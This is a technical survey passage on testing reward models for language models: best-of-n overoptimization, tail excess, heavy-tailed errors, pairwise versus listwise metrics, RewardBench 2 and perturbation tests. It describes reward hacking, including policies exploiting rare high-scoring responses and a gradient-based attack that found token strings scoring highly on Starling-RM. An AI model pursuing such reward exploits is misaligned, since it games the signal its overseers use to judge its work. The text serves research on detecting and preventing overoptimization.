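Tied scores need careful handling. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 combinations of reward model and task. In the median combination, 73% of prompts had at least two responses with the same score. They gave each tied response the average gold score of its tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

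### The top of the ranking decides the result

Rank all the responses a policy might write to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be a response's position, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Let Q(u) be the average gold score of responses at position u. A response at u beats the other n − 1 draws with probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner, so the winner's position has density n·u^(n−1). The expected gold score under best-of-n is therefore

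V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly except at the very top. Gold quality equals u up to position 0.99, but the top 1% of responses are faulty and worth nothing. The integral is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1):

| n | 1 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Only 2% of random pairs contain a faulty response, so pairwise accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-64 returns a faulty response 47% of the time, and its responses are on average barely better than a single draw.

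Gui and colleagues also give a formula for the value of one more sample:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new draw matters only if it beats the current winner. A change in Q at position u therefore counts when the first n draws all land below u and the new one lands above it. These events have probabilities u^n and 1 − u. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so each additional sample mostly tests the top 1/n of the ranking. In the example, the gain from the good responses and the loss from the faulty ones cancel exactly between n = 9 and n = 10.

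Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the same description of best-of-n to find the best number of samples. They set the derivative of V to zero, which gives

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

For the example above, the solution is n ≈ 9.5. The method needs gold scores for a sample of responses, but only once for each policy and reward model. In a test on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, it located the peak whenever the gold score rose and then fell. In some cases the proxy scores conflicted with the gold scores throughout, and the best choice was not to select.

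They also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold signal, V(n) either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is not true of every bounded signal. Suppose responses are worth 0 below position 0.5, 1 from 0.5 to 0.99, 0 from 0.99 to 0.99999, and 1 above that. Then V is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.01 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 1,000,000, so it turns twice. Gui and colleagues prove a correct version, in which V(n) has at most as many turns as Q(u). If Q has a single peak, it is safe to stop at the first n where the gold score stops rising. Otherwise, the score could recover after a decline, or decline again after a recovery.

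### How the largest errors are distributed

The shape of Q near the top depends on how the reward model's largest errors arise. Suppose half of all responses are correct (worth 1) and half are wrong (worth 0). The reward model's score is this value plus a random error. A response that scores 10 is either correct with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10. The odds that it is correct are the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10.

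| Distribution of the error | Correct at score 3 | At score 5 | At score 10 | At score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 55% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct and 2 if wrong | 45% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The normal density falls by a larger factor with every extra point, so an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 9, and a high score is strong evidence of a correct response. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with every extra point, so beyond a certain score, higher scores provide no further information. Student's t has heavy tails. Its density falls so slowly that an error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so an extreme score provides almost no evidence about quality.

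Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded true quality and any error independent of it. As n increases, the average quality of the selected response approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off below it with Laplace errors, and returns to that of a random response with heavy-tailed errors. In the heavy-tailed case, average quality must peak at some finite n if selection ever helps. In the table's Student's t example, it peaks at n = 11. Independent noise can therefore cause overoptimization, although it could not in the earlier calculation, which assumed normal errors.

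A higher correlation between score and quality delays the decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with very heavy tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because all the errors are normal and pairwise accuracy is 67%, well above chance. The reward model is less consistent on wrong responses, so they get nearly all the extreme scores. In one simulation with this kind of error, pairwise accuracy was 83%, but the gold score peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.60 at n = 512, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73. In another, with a lower correlation, best-of-512 was worse than a random pick.

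No finite pool of responses can rule out a decline in the gold signal at larger n. A fault confined to the top 1/100,000 of responses changes the best-of-1024 result by at most about 1% of the gold signal's range, but it would determine almost the entire result at n = 1,000,000. Adding a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors to a well-behaved reward model also makes the gold signal eventually decline as n grows, and a smaller share only delays the decline.

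### From selection to training

In theory, best-of-n is closely related to reinforcement learning. The policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Sampling from this policy directly is impractical, but Khalaf and colleagues found a simple approximation called best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number of samples (one plus a Poisson variable) and keeps the highest-scoring response. For the same average score, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum. If training reached this optimum, one pool of responses would be enough to simulate it.

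This result assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which one can arrange by replacing each score with its position in the ranking. The replacement doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it can affect reinforcement learning, which uses their values. For example, the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model that Razin and colleagues built has the same best-of-n curve as the gold model, but it trained a policy slowly.

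The size of the scores matters most when they have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality. For example, suppose the share of responses scoring above t is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The average score is 1.5, and one response in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that writes such a response one time in a thousand, and is otherwise unchanged, has an average score of about 16.5. Its KL divergence is only 0.02 nats because so little of its output has changed. A KL penalty would hardly discourage this policy, and a best-of-n test of practical size would almost never sample one of these responses.

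The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

They examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores that Starling-RM-7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also used a gradient-based attack to search for high-scoring strings of tokens. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but it was very improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would provide little incentive to produce it.

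This is weak evidence against heavy tails, since 16,000 samples could easily miss a rare heavy-tailed component, but it does suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues propose instead that the errors depend on quality, in that the features that mistakenly raise a response's score also make it worse. Best-of-n can detect such errors if the starting policy produces those features often enough.

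### Tail excess in real reward models

To measure the top of the ranking directly, Gui and colleagues define the tail excess:

tail excess = average gold score of the top-scoring responses − average gold score of all responses.

A negative tail excess means that the responses the reward model scores highest are worse than average. They computed it on the checkable tasks in PPE, which have 32 responses per prompt, and took the top four as the tail. Of the 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks, six had a negative tail excess, all on the coding task, MBPP-Plus.

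| Reward model on MBPP-Plus | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
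| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

For four of these reward models, any amount of selection made the code worse. Only Eurus-RM-7B had a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation and explanatory text. This comparison is descriptive, so it doesn't show that these features caused the high scores.

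They then tested whether tail excess could identify the combinations where limiting n would help. For each combination, they split the prompts in half, chose the best limit on one half and measured the gain on the other, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly helped in 9 of the 130 combinations. Tail excess identified these with a ROC AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairwise accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042.

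These data don't show that tail excess is a better warning sign than ordinary accuracy. In the table, none of the six failing reward models ranked more than 54% of the coding pairs correctly, so accuracy alone was enough to identify them. None of these real reward models resembled the simulated one that had 83% accuracy and a steep decline. Pools much larger than 32 might give a different result, because they could reveal faults in the top 1% or 0.1% that accuracy misses.

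Tail excess also indicates which values of n are at risk. In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, a reward model from the Tulu 3 project had a tail excess of +0.054 in the top 1%, and its best-of-n curve had no clear decline. When the model received the answers without the problems, presented as if a user had written them, its tail excess fell to −0.031. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 points by n = 256. Replacing the problem with a placeholder but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the missing problem alone does not explain the failure.

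### Best-of-16 results compared with PPO results

The experiments by Malik and colleagues allow a more direct test of whether best-of-n sampling can stand in for reinforcement learning. They ran best-of-16 sampling with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers, on tasks from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and general reasoning. Across the 113 reward models, average best-of-16 results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

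They had tried stronger policies, but those got so many answers right that the choice among 16 responses made little difference. In general, best-of-n is less useful for testing reward models with strong policies, because a reward model can't do much harm or good by choosing among responses that are nearly all good.

For PPO, they started from the same policy and trained it against 17 reward models. They scored each trained policy on nine benchmarks and reported its best checkpoint, so the results would not show a later decline. The starting policy scored 54.1. The best-of-16 and PPO scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so they are not on the same scale.

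| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, trained on prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tulu lineage, made deliberately bad with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

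Of the 17 reward models, the three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest best-of-16 scores. Under PPO, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the first group in the table improved it by 5.4 to 6.6. Loosening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

One comparison isolates the effect of lineage. Three reward models had the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but differed in their starting model. The two built from Tulu scored 53.0 and 53.6 under best-of-16 and 60.3 and 59.5 under PPO. The one built from Llama Instruct scored highest under best-of-16, at 54.7, but lowest under PPO, at 56.4. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later training was enough to reverse the order.

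Across all 17 reward models, best-of-16 and PPO results have a correlation of 0.85 in the published scores. But this comes almost entirely from the three deliberately bad models. Without them, the correlation is −0.54, mainly because of the three Llama-based models. Within the group of nine it is about −0.1, though their PPO results are so close together that the order may be mostly noise. In this experiment, best-of-16 identified the badly broken reward models but did not help choose among the rest.

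Other evidence is more favourable. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics study, γ predicted PPO accuracy well, even though it summarizes best-of-n curves (up to n = 1,024) and the reward models came from several model families. Razin and colleagues' policies also improved, according to their gold model, when trained with reward models from other families. A difference in lineage is therefore not always harmful, and Malik and colleagues' experiments don't establish why it was harmful in theirs. Best-of-n results may have carried over to PPO better in the mathematics study because of the larger n, the single subject or the wider range of reward model quality.

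### What best-of-n cannot reach

Best-of-n can only select from responses that the starting policy samples. If the policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, a pool of 1,024 will contain it for about 0.1% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can gradually make a rare response common. For example, an exploit might combine three features that each appear independently in 1% of responses, so all three appear together in one response in a million. If each feature raises the score on its own, training can make each one more common until responses routinely contain all three.

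Best-of-n also tests the reward model on a single, fixed policy, whereas every update in reinforcement learning changes the responses the reward model has to score. In the coding results from Gui and colleagues, Eurus-RM-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct and −0.127 on responses from Claude 3 Haiku. Selecting the programs it scored highest therefore helped with the Llama responses. The other five reward models with negative averages also had positive values for some policies and negative ones for others. A reward model that passes with the starting policy could therefore fail with the policy that training produces.

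Finally, reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. Best-of-1024 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt. PPO runs can exceed 100 nats, although KL divergence exaggerates the gap between the two methods. Average proxy reward is a better guide to whether a best-of-n test covered the relevant range. If the trained policy's average exceeds that of best-of-n at the largest n tested, training has gone beyond the range the test covered.

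### What a pass or a failure justifies

A best-of-n test is direct evidence of how well a reward model will work for a developer who plans to use best-of-n sampling. If the gold score is still rising at n = 64, the result supports using the reward model for best-of-64 with that policy and similar prompts, but not for best-of-1,000. If the gold score falls, the developer can limit n to the value where the score peaked or choose another reward model.

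Passing a best-of-n test rules out only the more common exploits that reinforcement learning could find. Suppose a tester draws 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and finds no exploits among the 500 winners. With 95% confidence, any exploit that always gets the top score and is equally likely on every prompt makes up less than about one in 170,000 of the policy's responses. But reinforcement learning could train a policy that starts at that rate to produce only the exploit, with a KL divergence of 12 nats from the original policy, which is well within the range of PPO.

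A clear decline under best-of-n is stronger evidence, because it shows that the starting policy already writes bad responses that score highly. Reinforcement learning samples many thousands of responses, so it is likely to find them too. Whether it makes them common depends on the KL penalty, the size of the scores and the length of training. The developer should therefore read the winning responses and watch for the same fault during training. A slightly lower score without a decline is not a reason to reject a reward model. In the group of nine, the reward model with the lowest best-of-16 score, 48.0, produced a policy that scored 60.2, about the same as the others.

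A compromise is to train the policy briefly against the reward model, draw a new pool of responses from the resulting checkpoint and repeat the best-of-n test. This requires one short training run and one more pool per reward model. The new pool includes some responses that the starting policy almost never produced, and the test may reveal a problem with lineage before the developer starts a full run.

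## Do listwise and margin-weighted scores beat pairwise accuracy?

Pairwise accuracy compares two responses to each prompt and records only which one scored higher. A benchmark can collect more information by scoring several responses per prompt, or by using the size of the margin between scores. Scoring several responses helps, but the choice of responses matters more than the formula that combines their scores. Margins are harder to use because each reward model has its own scale.

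### The metrics on one example

Suppose two reward models, P and Q, score the same five responses to one prompt.

| Response | Correct? | Gold score | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | Yes | 8 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| C | No | 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| D | No | 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| E | No | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Reward model P ranks them A, C, D, B, E, and reward model Q ranks them C, A, B, D, E. Each gets two of the six correct–incorrect pairs wrong.

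| Metric | Calculation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over pairs | Share of the six correct–incorrect pairs in the right order | 67% | 67% |
| Listwise accuracy | Does A outscore C, D and E? | Yes | No |
| Strict score | Do A and B both outscore C, D and E? | No | No |
| Kendall correlation | (Pairs in gold order − pairs in reverse order) / all ten pairs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | 0.70 | 0.70 |
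| Pearson correlation | Correlation between the scores themselves | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| NDCG | Agreement with the gold ranking, weighted toward the top | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Margin-weighted accuracy | Share of the six pairs' total margin that lies in correctly ordered pairs | 86% | 95% |
| Calibration error | Gap between predicted and actual accuracy | 0.14 | 0.15 |

NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) comes from research on search engines. Each response gets a value from 4 (best) to 0 (worst) according to its gold rank. The unnormalized score is the sum of these values, each divided by log₂(position + 1), where position is the response's place in the reward model's ranking. For P, the sum is 4/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 3/2.32 + 0 = 7.05. A perfect ranking would give 7.32, so P's NDCG is 7.05/7.32 = 0.96.

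The calibration error uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each margin into a predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is better. P's margins imply 81% accuracy on these pairs, but its actual accuracy is only 67%. A real test groups pairs with similar margins and averages the gaps between predicted and actual accuracy across the groups.

ROC AUC, a standard measure for classifiers, is the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. For a single prompt, it equals pairwise accuracy averaged over all pairs of correct and incorrect responses. Across a benchmark, it also compares responses to different prompts, so scores must be comparable across prompts.

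Neither reward model is better for every purpose. Picking the highest-scoring of these five responses returns the best answer with P and a wrong one with Q. But a very small amount of optimization would gain slightly more with Q, because the early gain depends on how well the scores correlate with the gold signal.

### How a listwise test magnifies differences

If a reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it scores the correct response above all of three incorrect ones 73% of the time (0.9³) and above all of nine 39% of the time (0.9⁹). For a reward model with 85% pairwise accuracy, these figures are 61% and 23%. The gap between the two models grows from 5 points with one incorrect response to 12 with three and 16 with nine.

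A wider gap between scores does not necessarily provide more information. With 500 prompts and independent errors, the 5-point gap would be about 2.4 standard errors with one pair per prompt. With nine incorrect responses per prompt, the gap would be 5.4 standard errors for listwise accuracy and 7.2 for the plain average over the nine pairs. The extra comparisons make the test more sensitive, but reducing them to a single pass or fail loses some of that sensitivity.

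A reward model's errors on a prompt are correlated because all the comparisons share the same correct response. If that response gets an unusually low score, it loses to many others at once. Suppose every response's score has its own normal error of the same size, and the model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. The correct response would then outscore all of three incorrect responses 78% of the time and all of nine 61% of the time, well above the 73% and 39% expected if errors were independent across comparisons.

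The published scores from Kim and colleagues show the same pattern. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked a correct solution above one randomly chosen incorrect solution on 75.1% of problems. If its errors were independent, it would have ranked the correct solution above all nine incorrect ones on 8% of problems, but it did so on 37.3%.

A listwise failure can occur because the reward model underrated the correct response or because it overrated one incorrect response, which may be an exploit. Counting how many incorrect responses outscore the correct one helps to distinguish these causes.

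### Five responses instead of two

Wen and colleagues compared ten metrics on their ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels. They calculated nine from five responses per prompt and used pairwise accuracy on two responses as the baseline. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the normalised drop ratio, their measure of how well the optimized policy performs.

| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
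|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Gold score of the top-scoring response | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Reciprocal gold rank of the top-scoring response | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| ξ correlation | 0.677 | 0.688 |
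| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Every five-response metric except calibration error beat the single pair, but only by 0.015 to 0.046. The best-of-n correlation was also steadier with all ten pairs, varying by about 0.015 across 64 random draws of test responses, compared with about 0.039 for the single pair.

The differences among the five-response metrics are too small to choose between them. Without ties, the Kendall correlation is twice the all-pairs accuracy, minus one, so the two should predict policy performance equally well. Their published correlations with policy performance differ by 0.009 and 0.015, so gaps of this size between other metrics are weak evidence that one is better.

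The ξ correlation did best by a small margin, but it gives a perfectly reversed ranking the same top score as a perfect one. It sorts the responses by gold score and adds up the jumps in proxy rank from each response to the next, and these jumps are equally small in both rankings. This did no harm here, where the reward models broadly agreed with one another, but it could give a high score to a reward model that prefers bad responses.

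Calibration error did badly because it doesn't measure how well a reward model ranks responses. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred. If it breaks ties at random, it will be right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Doubling all of a reward model's scores also changes its calibration error without changing which responses it prefers.

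Because more responses cost more to label, Wen and colleagues also tested how best to divide a fixed total number of responses. Having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. This advantage shrank as the test set grew, and the correlation levelled off beyond about 5,500 responses.

The answer changed when they fixed the number of human comparisons instead. They simulated annotators who make mistakes, choosing the better of two responses 88% of the time when the gold scores differ by one point, and used a sorting algorithm to rank each set of responses. Labelling a pair takes one comparison, but sorting five responses can take seven, so 700 comparisons yield either 700 pairs or about 100 ranked sets of five. Under best-of-n, the larger sets still predicted policy quality better, although when the total number of comparisons was small, the benefit quickly faded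 as the sets grew. Under PPO, the larger sets had no significant advantage. The case for larger sets is stronger when a program does the labelling, because each extra response then adds little work.

### Sixteen ways to build a test

Kim and colleagues tested 14 reward models on the same mathematics problems with 16 designs that varied both the responses and the scoring. They then calculated how closely each design's scores followed γ, their measure of the degree of overoptimization. In the table, "rewritten" means that GPT-4o turned the human solution into a step-by-step one, and "restyled" means three versions of one GPT-4o solution (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting). The last two columns give each design's r² with γ for the two policies, using answer accuracy as the gold signal.

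| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | MetaMATH | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | Gemma 2 27B | One pair | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Human | Qwen1.5 7B | One pair | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Human | One, from varied models | One pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rewritten | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten | Gemma 2 27B | One pair | 0.50 | 0.40 |
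| Rewritten | Qwen1.5 7B | One pair | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Rewritten | One, from varied models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten | Three restyled | Listwise | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten | Three, from varied models | Listwise | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three restyled | Three restyled | Average over pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three restyled | Three, from varied models | Average over pairs | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Rewritten | Nine, from varied models | Listwise | 0.94 | 0.80 |
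| Rewritten | Nine, from varied models | Average over pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three, from varied models | Three, from varied models | Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The choice of responses had the largest effect. With scoring fixed at one pair, changing the responses raised r² for the MetaMATH policy from 0.03 to 0.82. With listwise scoring against three incorrect solutions, replacing restyled versions of one solution with solutions from various models raised r² from 0.21 to 0.92.

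Adding more incorrect solutions from varied models helped less, and most of the gain came from going from one to three.

The effect of the scoring formula is clearest in the last two rows because they use identical responses. Strict scoring followed γ more closely for both policies. This is partly expected, because γ comes from best-of-n curves.

The two rows with nine incorrect solutions are a less reliable comparison because the published averages may not follow the stated formula. An average over nine pairs should be close to the score with one randomly chosen incorrect solution, but ArmoRM scored 42.2% on the average and 67.5% on the single pair, and the other 13 reward models have similar gaps.

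Restyled solutions probably did poorly because they repeat the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used a language model to measure differences in meaning and found that incorrect solutions from varied models were almost five times as diverse as restyled ones. Length differences between the styles do not explain the poor result, because r² fell from 0.41 to 0.34 when they compared only solutions in the same style.

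Taking all the incorrect solutions from one model also makes the result depend on which model the researchers picked. With rewritten correct solutions, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across four source models, compared with 0.82 when the incorrect solutions came from varied models. With varied models, a new random draw changed r² by only 0.001.

Fourteen reward models are enough to separate the worst designs from the best, but not to rank the best ones, because the 95% interval for an r² of 0.82 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.94.

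### RewardBench 2 and the Ties score

Malik and colleagues used the listwise format for a general benchmark, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). In the first five, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each prompt in the ties domain counts almost five times as much as each prompt in the focus domain.

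The responses come from 20 models and from human writers. One reason for using so many is that reward models tend to favour text from the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues found this by having eight models answer 977 prompts and comparing how different reward models ranked the answers. For precise instruction following, however, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so that a reward model can't pick the response that follows the instruction just because a better model wrote it.

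Each Ties prompt, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally good answers. The score combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and the second checks whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose one reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.4 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.0. The gap between the lowest correct answer and brown is 1.4, and the spread among the correct answers is 0.6, so the model passes both tests. A second reward model gives red 6.0, green 3.0, blue 2.4 and brown 1.0. It also ranks every correct answer above brown, but its spread of 3.6 is larger than its gap of 1.4, so it fails the second test.

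The difference could matter in training. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy under the first reward model multiplies the odds of red over green by about 1.5. Under the second, the factor is about 20, and the policy would answer "red" nearly every time for no good reason. It is still unclear whether a high Ties score leads to better policies. Ties scores correlated less with best-of-16 results than scores in most of the other domains did, and Malik and colleagues point out that none of their tasks directly tests the ability Ties measures.

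Some evidence suggests that the listwise format itself helps. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, found that its best-of-n scores generally correlated better than its pairwise scores with reward models' performance in alignment tasks. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, reports both pairwise and listwise accuracy and treats listwise accuracy as closer to selection in practice.

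But the format isn't decisive. Malik and colleagues published scores on several benchmarks for the 17 reward models they used in PPO. Without the three they had deliberately made bad, the correlations with best-of-16 results are:

| Benchmark | Format | Correlation with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | One pair | 0.88 |
| RM-Bench | Average over nine pairs of restyled responses | 0.81 |
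| RewardBench 2 | One against three, plus Ties | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | One pair | 0.43 |

The best and worst predictors both use single pairs. Restyled responses also did well here, unlike in the mathematics study, so the best design may depend on the subject. With only 14 reward models, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

### Why raw margins are not comparable

A margin of 2 can mean different things for different reward models, because subtracting one score from another removes any constant offset but not a difference in scale.

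Training affects the scale of the scores in ways that have little to do with quality. Once a reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling its scores still lowers the loss, so longer training can widen the margins without changing any ranking. Wen and colleagues added a penalty on large scores, which narrows the margins. Noisy labels also narrow them. If 15% of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction for an obviously better response is an 85% chance of winning, which corresponds to a margin of 1.73. With 5% flipped, the margin would be 2.94.

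*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that if people only compare responses, there may be no true numerical reward for the scores to match, only an order. The paper therefore measures a reward model's error by comparing its order with the true order on pairs of responses. A reversed pair counts as a full error, and a pair tied in only one of the two orders counts as half. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this measure.

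Several normalizations make margins more comparable, and each loses something:

- Replacing scores with ranks within each prompt removes the scale completely, but also the margins. Malik and colleagues did this to compare how reward models treat text from different sources.
- Rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 keeps relative margins. Frick and colleagues did this before calculating ROC AUC. One extreme score can squeeze all the others together, and a prompt on which all the scores are nearly equal gets stretched to the full range.
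- Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores has a similar drawback, but it matches what GRPO does in training.
- Dividing all of a reward model's scores by one number, such as their typical standard deviation within a prompt on a shared set of responses, preserves differences between prompts. It can still reveal prompts on which the reward model barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

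The last option is the safest for a margin-weighted accuracy meant to predict PPO results, because scores too close together slow PPO down. Margin-weighted accuracy as defined above doesn't change if all the scores double, but prompts with unusually large margins can dominate it. There is little evidence that margin-weighted accuracy would predict policies better than plain accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, the Pearson correlation, which uses the size of the scores, did no better than the Spearman correlation, which uses only their order.

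### Why plain accuracy did best in PPE

Frick and colleagues' findings seem to favour pairwise accuracy. When people voted on policies trained with nine reward models, accuracy on human votes best predicted the results, while Spearman and Kendall correlations barely predicted them. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, however, these correlations did slightly better than accuracy.

The two studies use the same names for different measurements. Wen and colleagues rank five responses to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues rank 20 language models using the human votes in PPE, which compare the models' responses, and check whether the reward model's ranking matches.

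Ranking whole models is much easier because errors on individual responses average out. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 comparisons. Athene-RM-70B agreed with only 66.6% of the votes, but its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. A reward model could get a perfect ranking by recognizing which model wrote each response. Such a reward model would be useless for training, because all the candidate responses in training come from the same policy.

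PPE's result also doesn't show that pairs are better than longer lists. Its human votes cover only two responses per prompt, so Frick and colleagues couldn't calculate listwise accuracy on them. These votes also came from the same website as the votes on the trained policies, so their advantage may come from the labels rather than the metric.

The correctness data allow a fairer comparison because they have 32 responses per prompt. On these data, ROC AUC and pairwise accuracy predicted how well the trained policies performed better than summaries of best-of-n curves. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the average over pairs predicted PPO results slightly better than the strict score, even though the strict score followed γ more closely. Both studies included at most ten trained policies per comparison, so the evidence for this pattern is still weak.

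Developers who plan to use best-of-n sampling should therefore give more weight to listwise accuracy, and those who plan to train a policy should look at the average over all pairs. A benchmark can report both without scoring more responses, because both are computed from the same scores.

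## How much do scores change when the wording changes?

The responses in an accuracy benchmark usually differ in many ways, so a reward model can pick the right one for the wrong reason. A perturbation test edits a response in one known way and measures how the score changes. An edit that preserves quality, such as paraphrasing, should not change the ranking, while one that reduces quality, such as introducing a false step into a calculation, should lower the score.

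A useless reward model can pass either the test on harmless paraphrases or the test on damaged responses. If it gives every response the same score, paraphrasing will never change its ranking. If it has memorized a benchmark's good responses and gives everything else a low score, it will score every damaged version lower, but also every harmless paraphrase.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found a reward model close to the constant one. They tested five process reward models, which score a solution step by step, on 4,687 mathematics solutions. They added redundant steps, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, or inserted confident words such as "clearly", and measured how much the correlation between score and correctness fell. For RLHFlow-PRM-8B it fell by at most 0.002, less than for any of the other four. But this model's correlation started at only 0.10, compared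 with 0.38 to 0.43 for the others, so it had little room to fall.

### Three measures of change

Studies of harmless edits use variants of three measures:

- accuracy loss = accuracy on the original pairs − accuracy on the edited pairs
- flip rate = share of pairs whose order changes
- standardized shift = (score after − score before) / usual spread of scores

Dividing by the usual spread, the standard deviation of the scores over ordinary responses to the same prompt, removes differences in scale.

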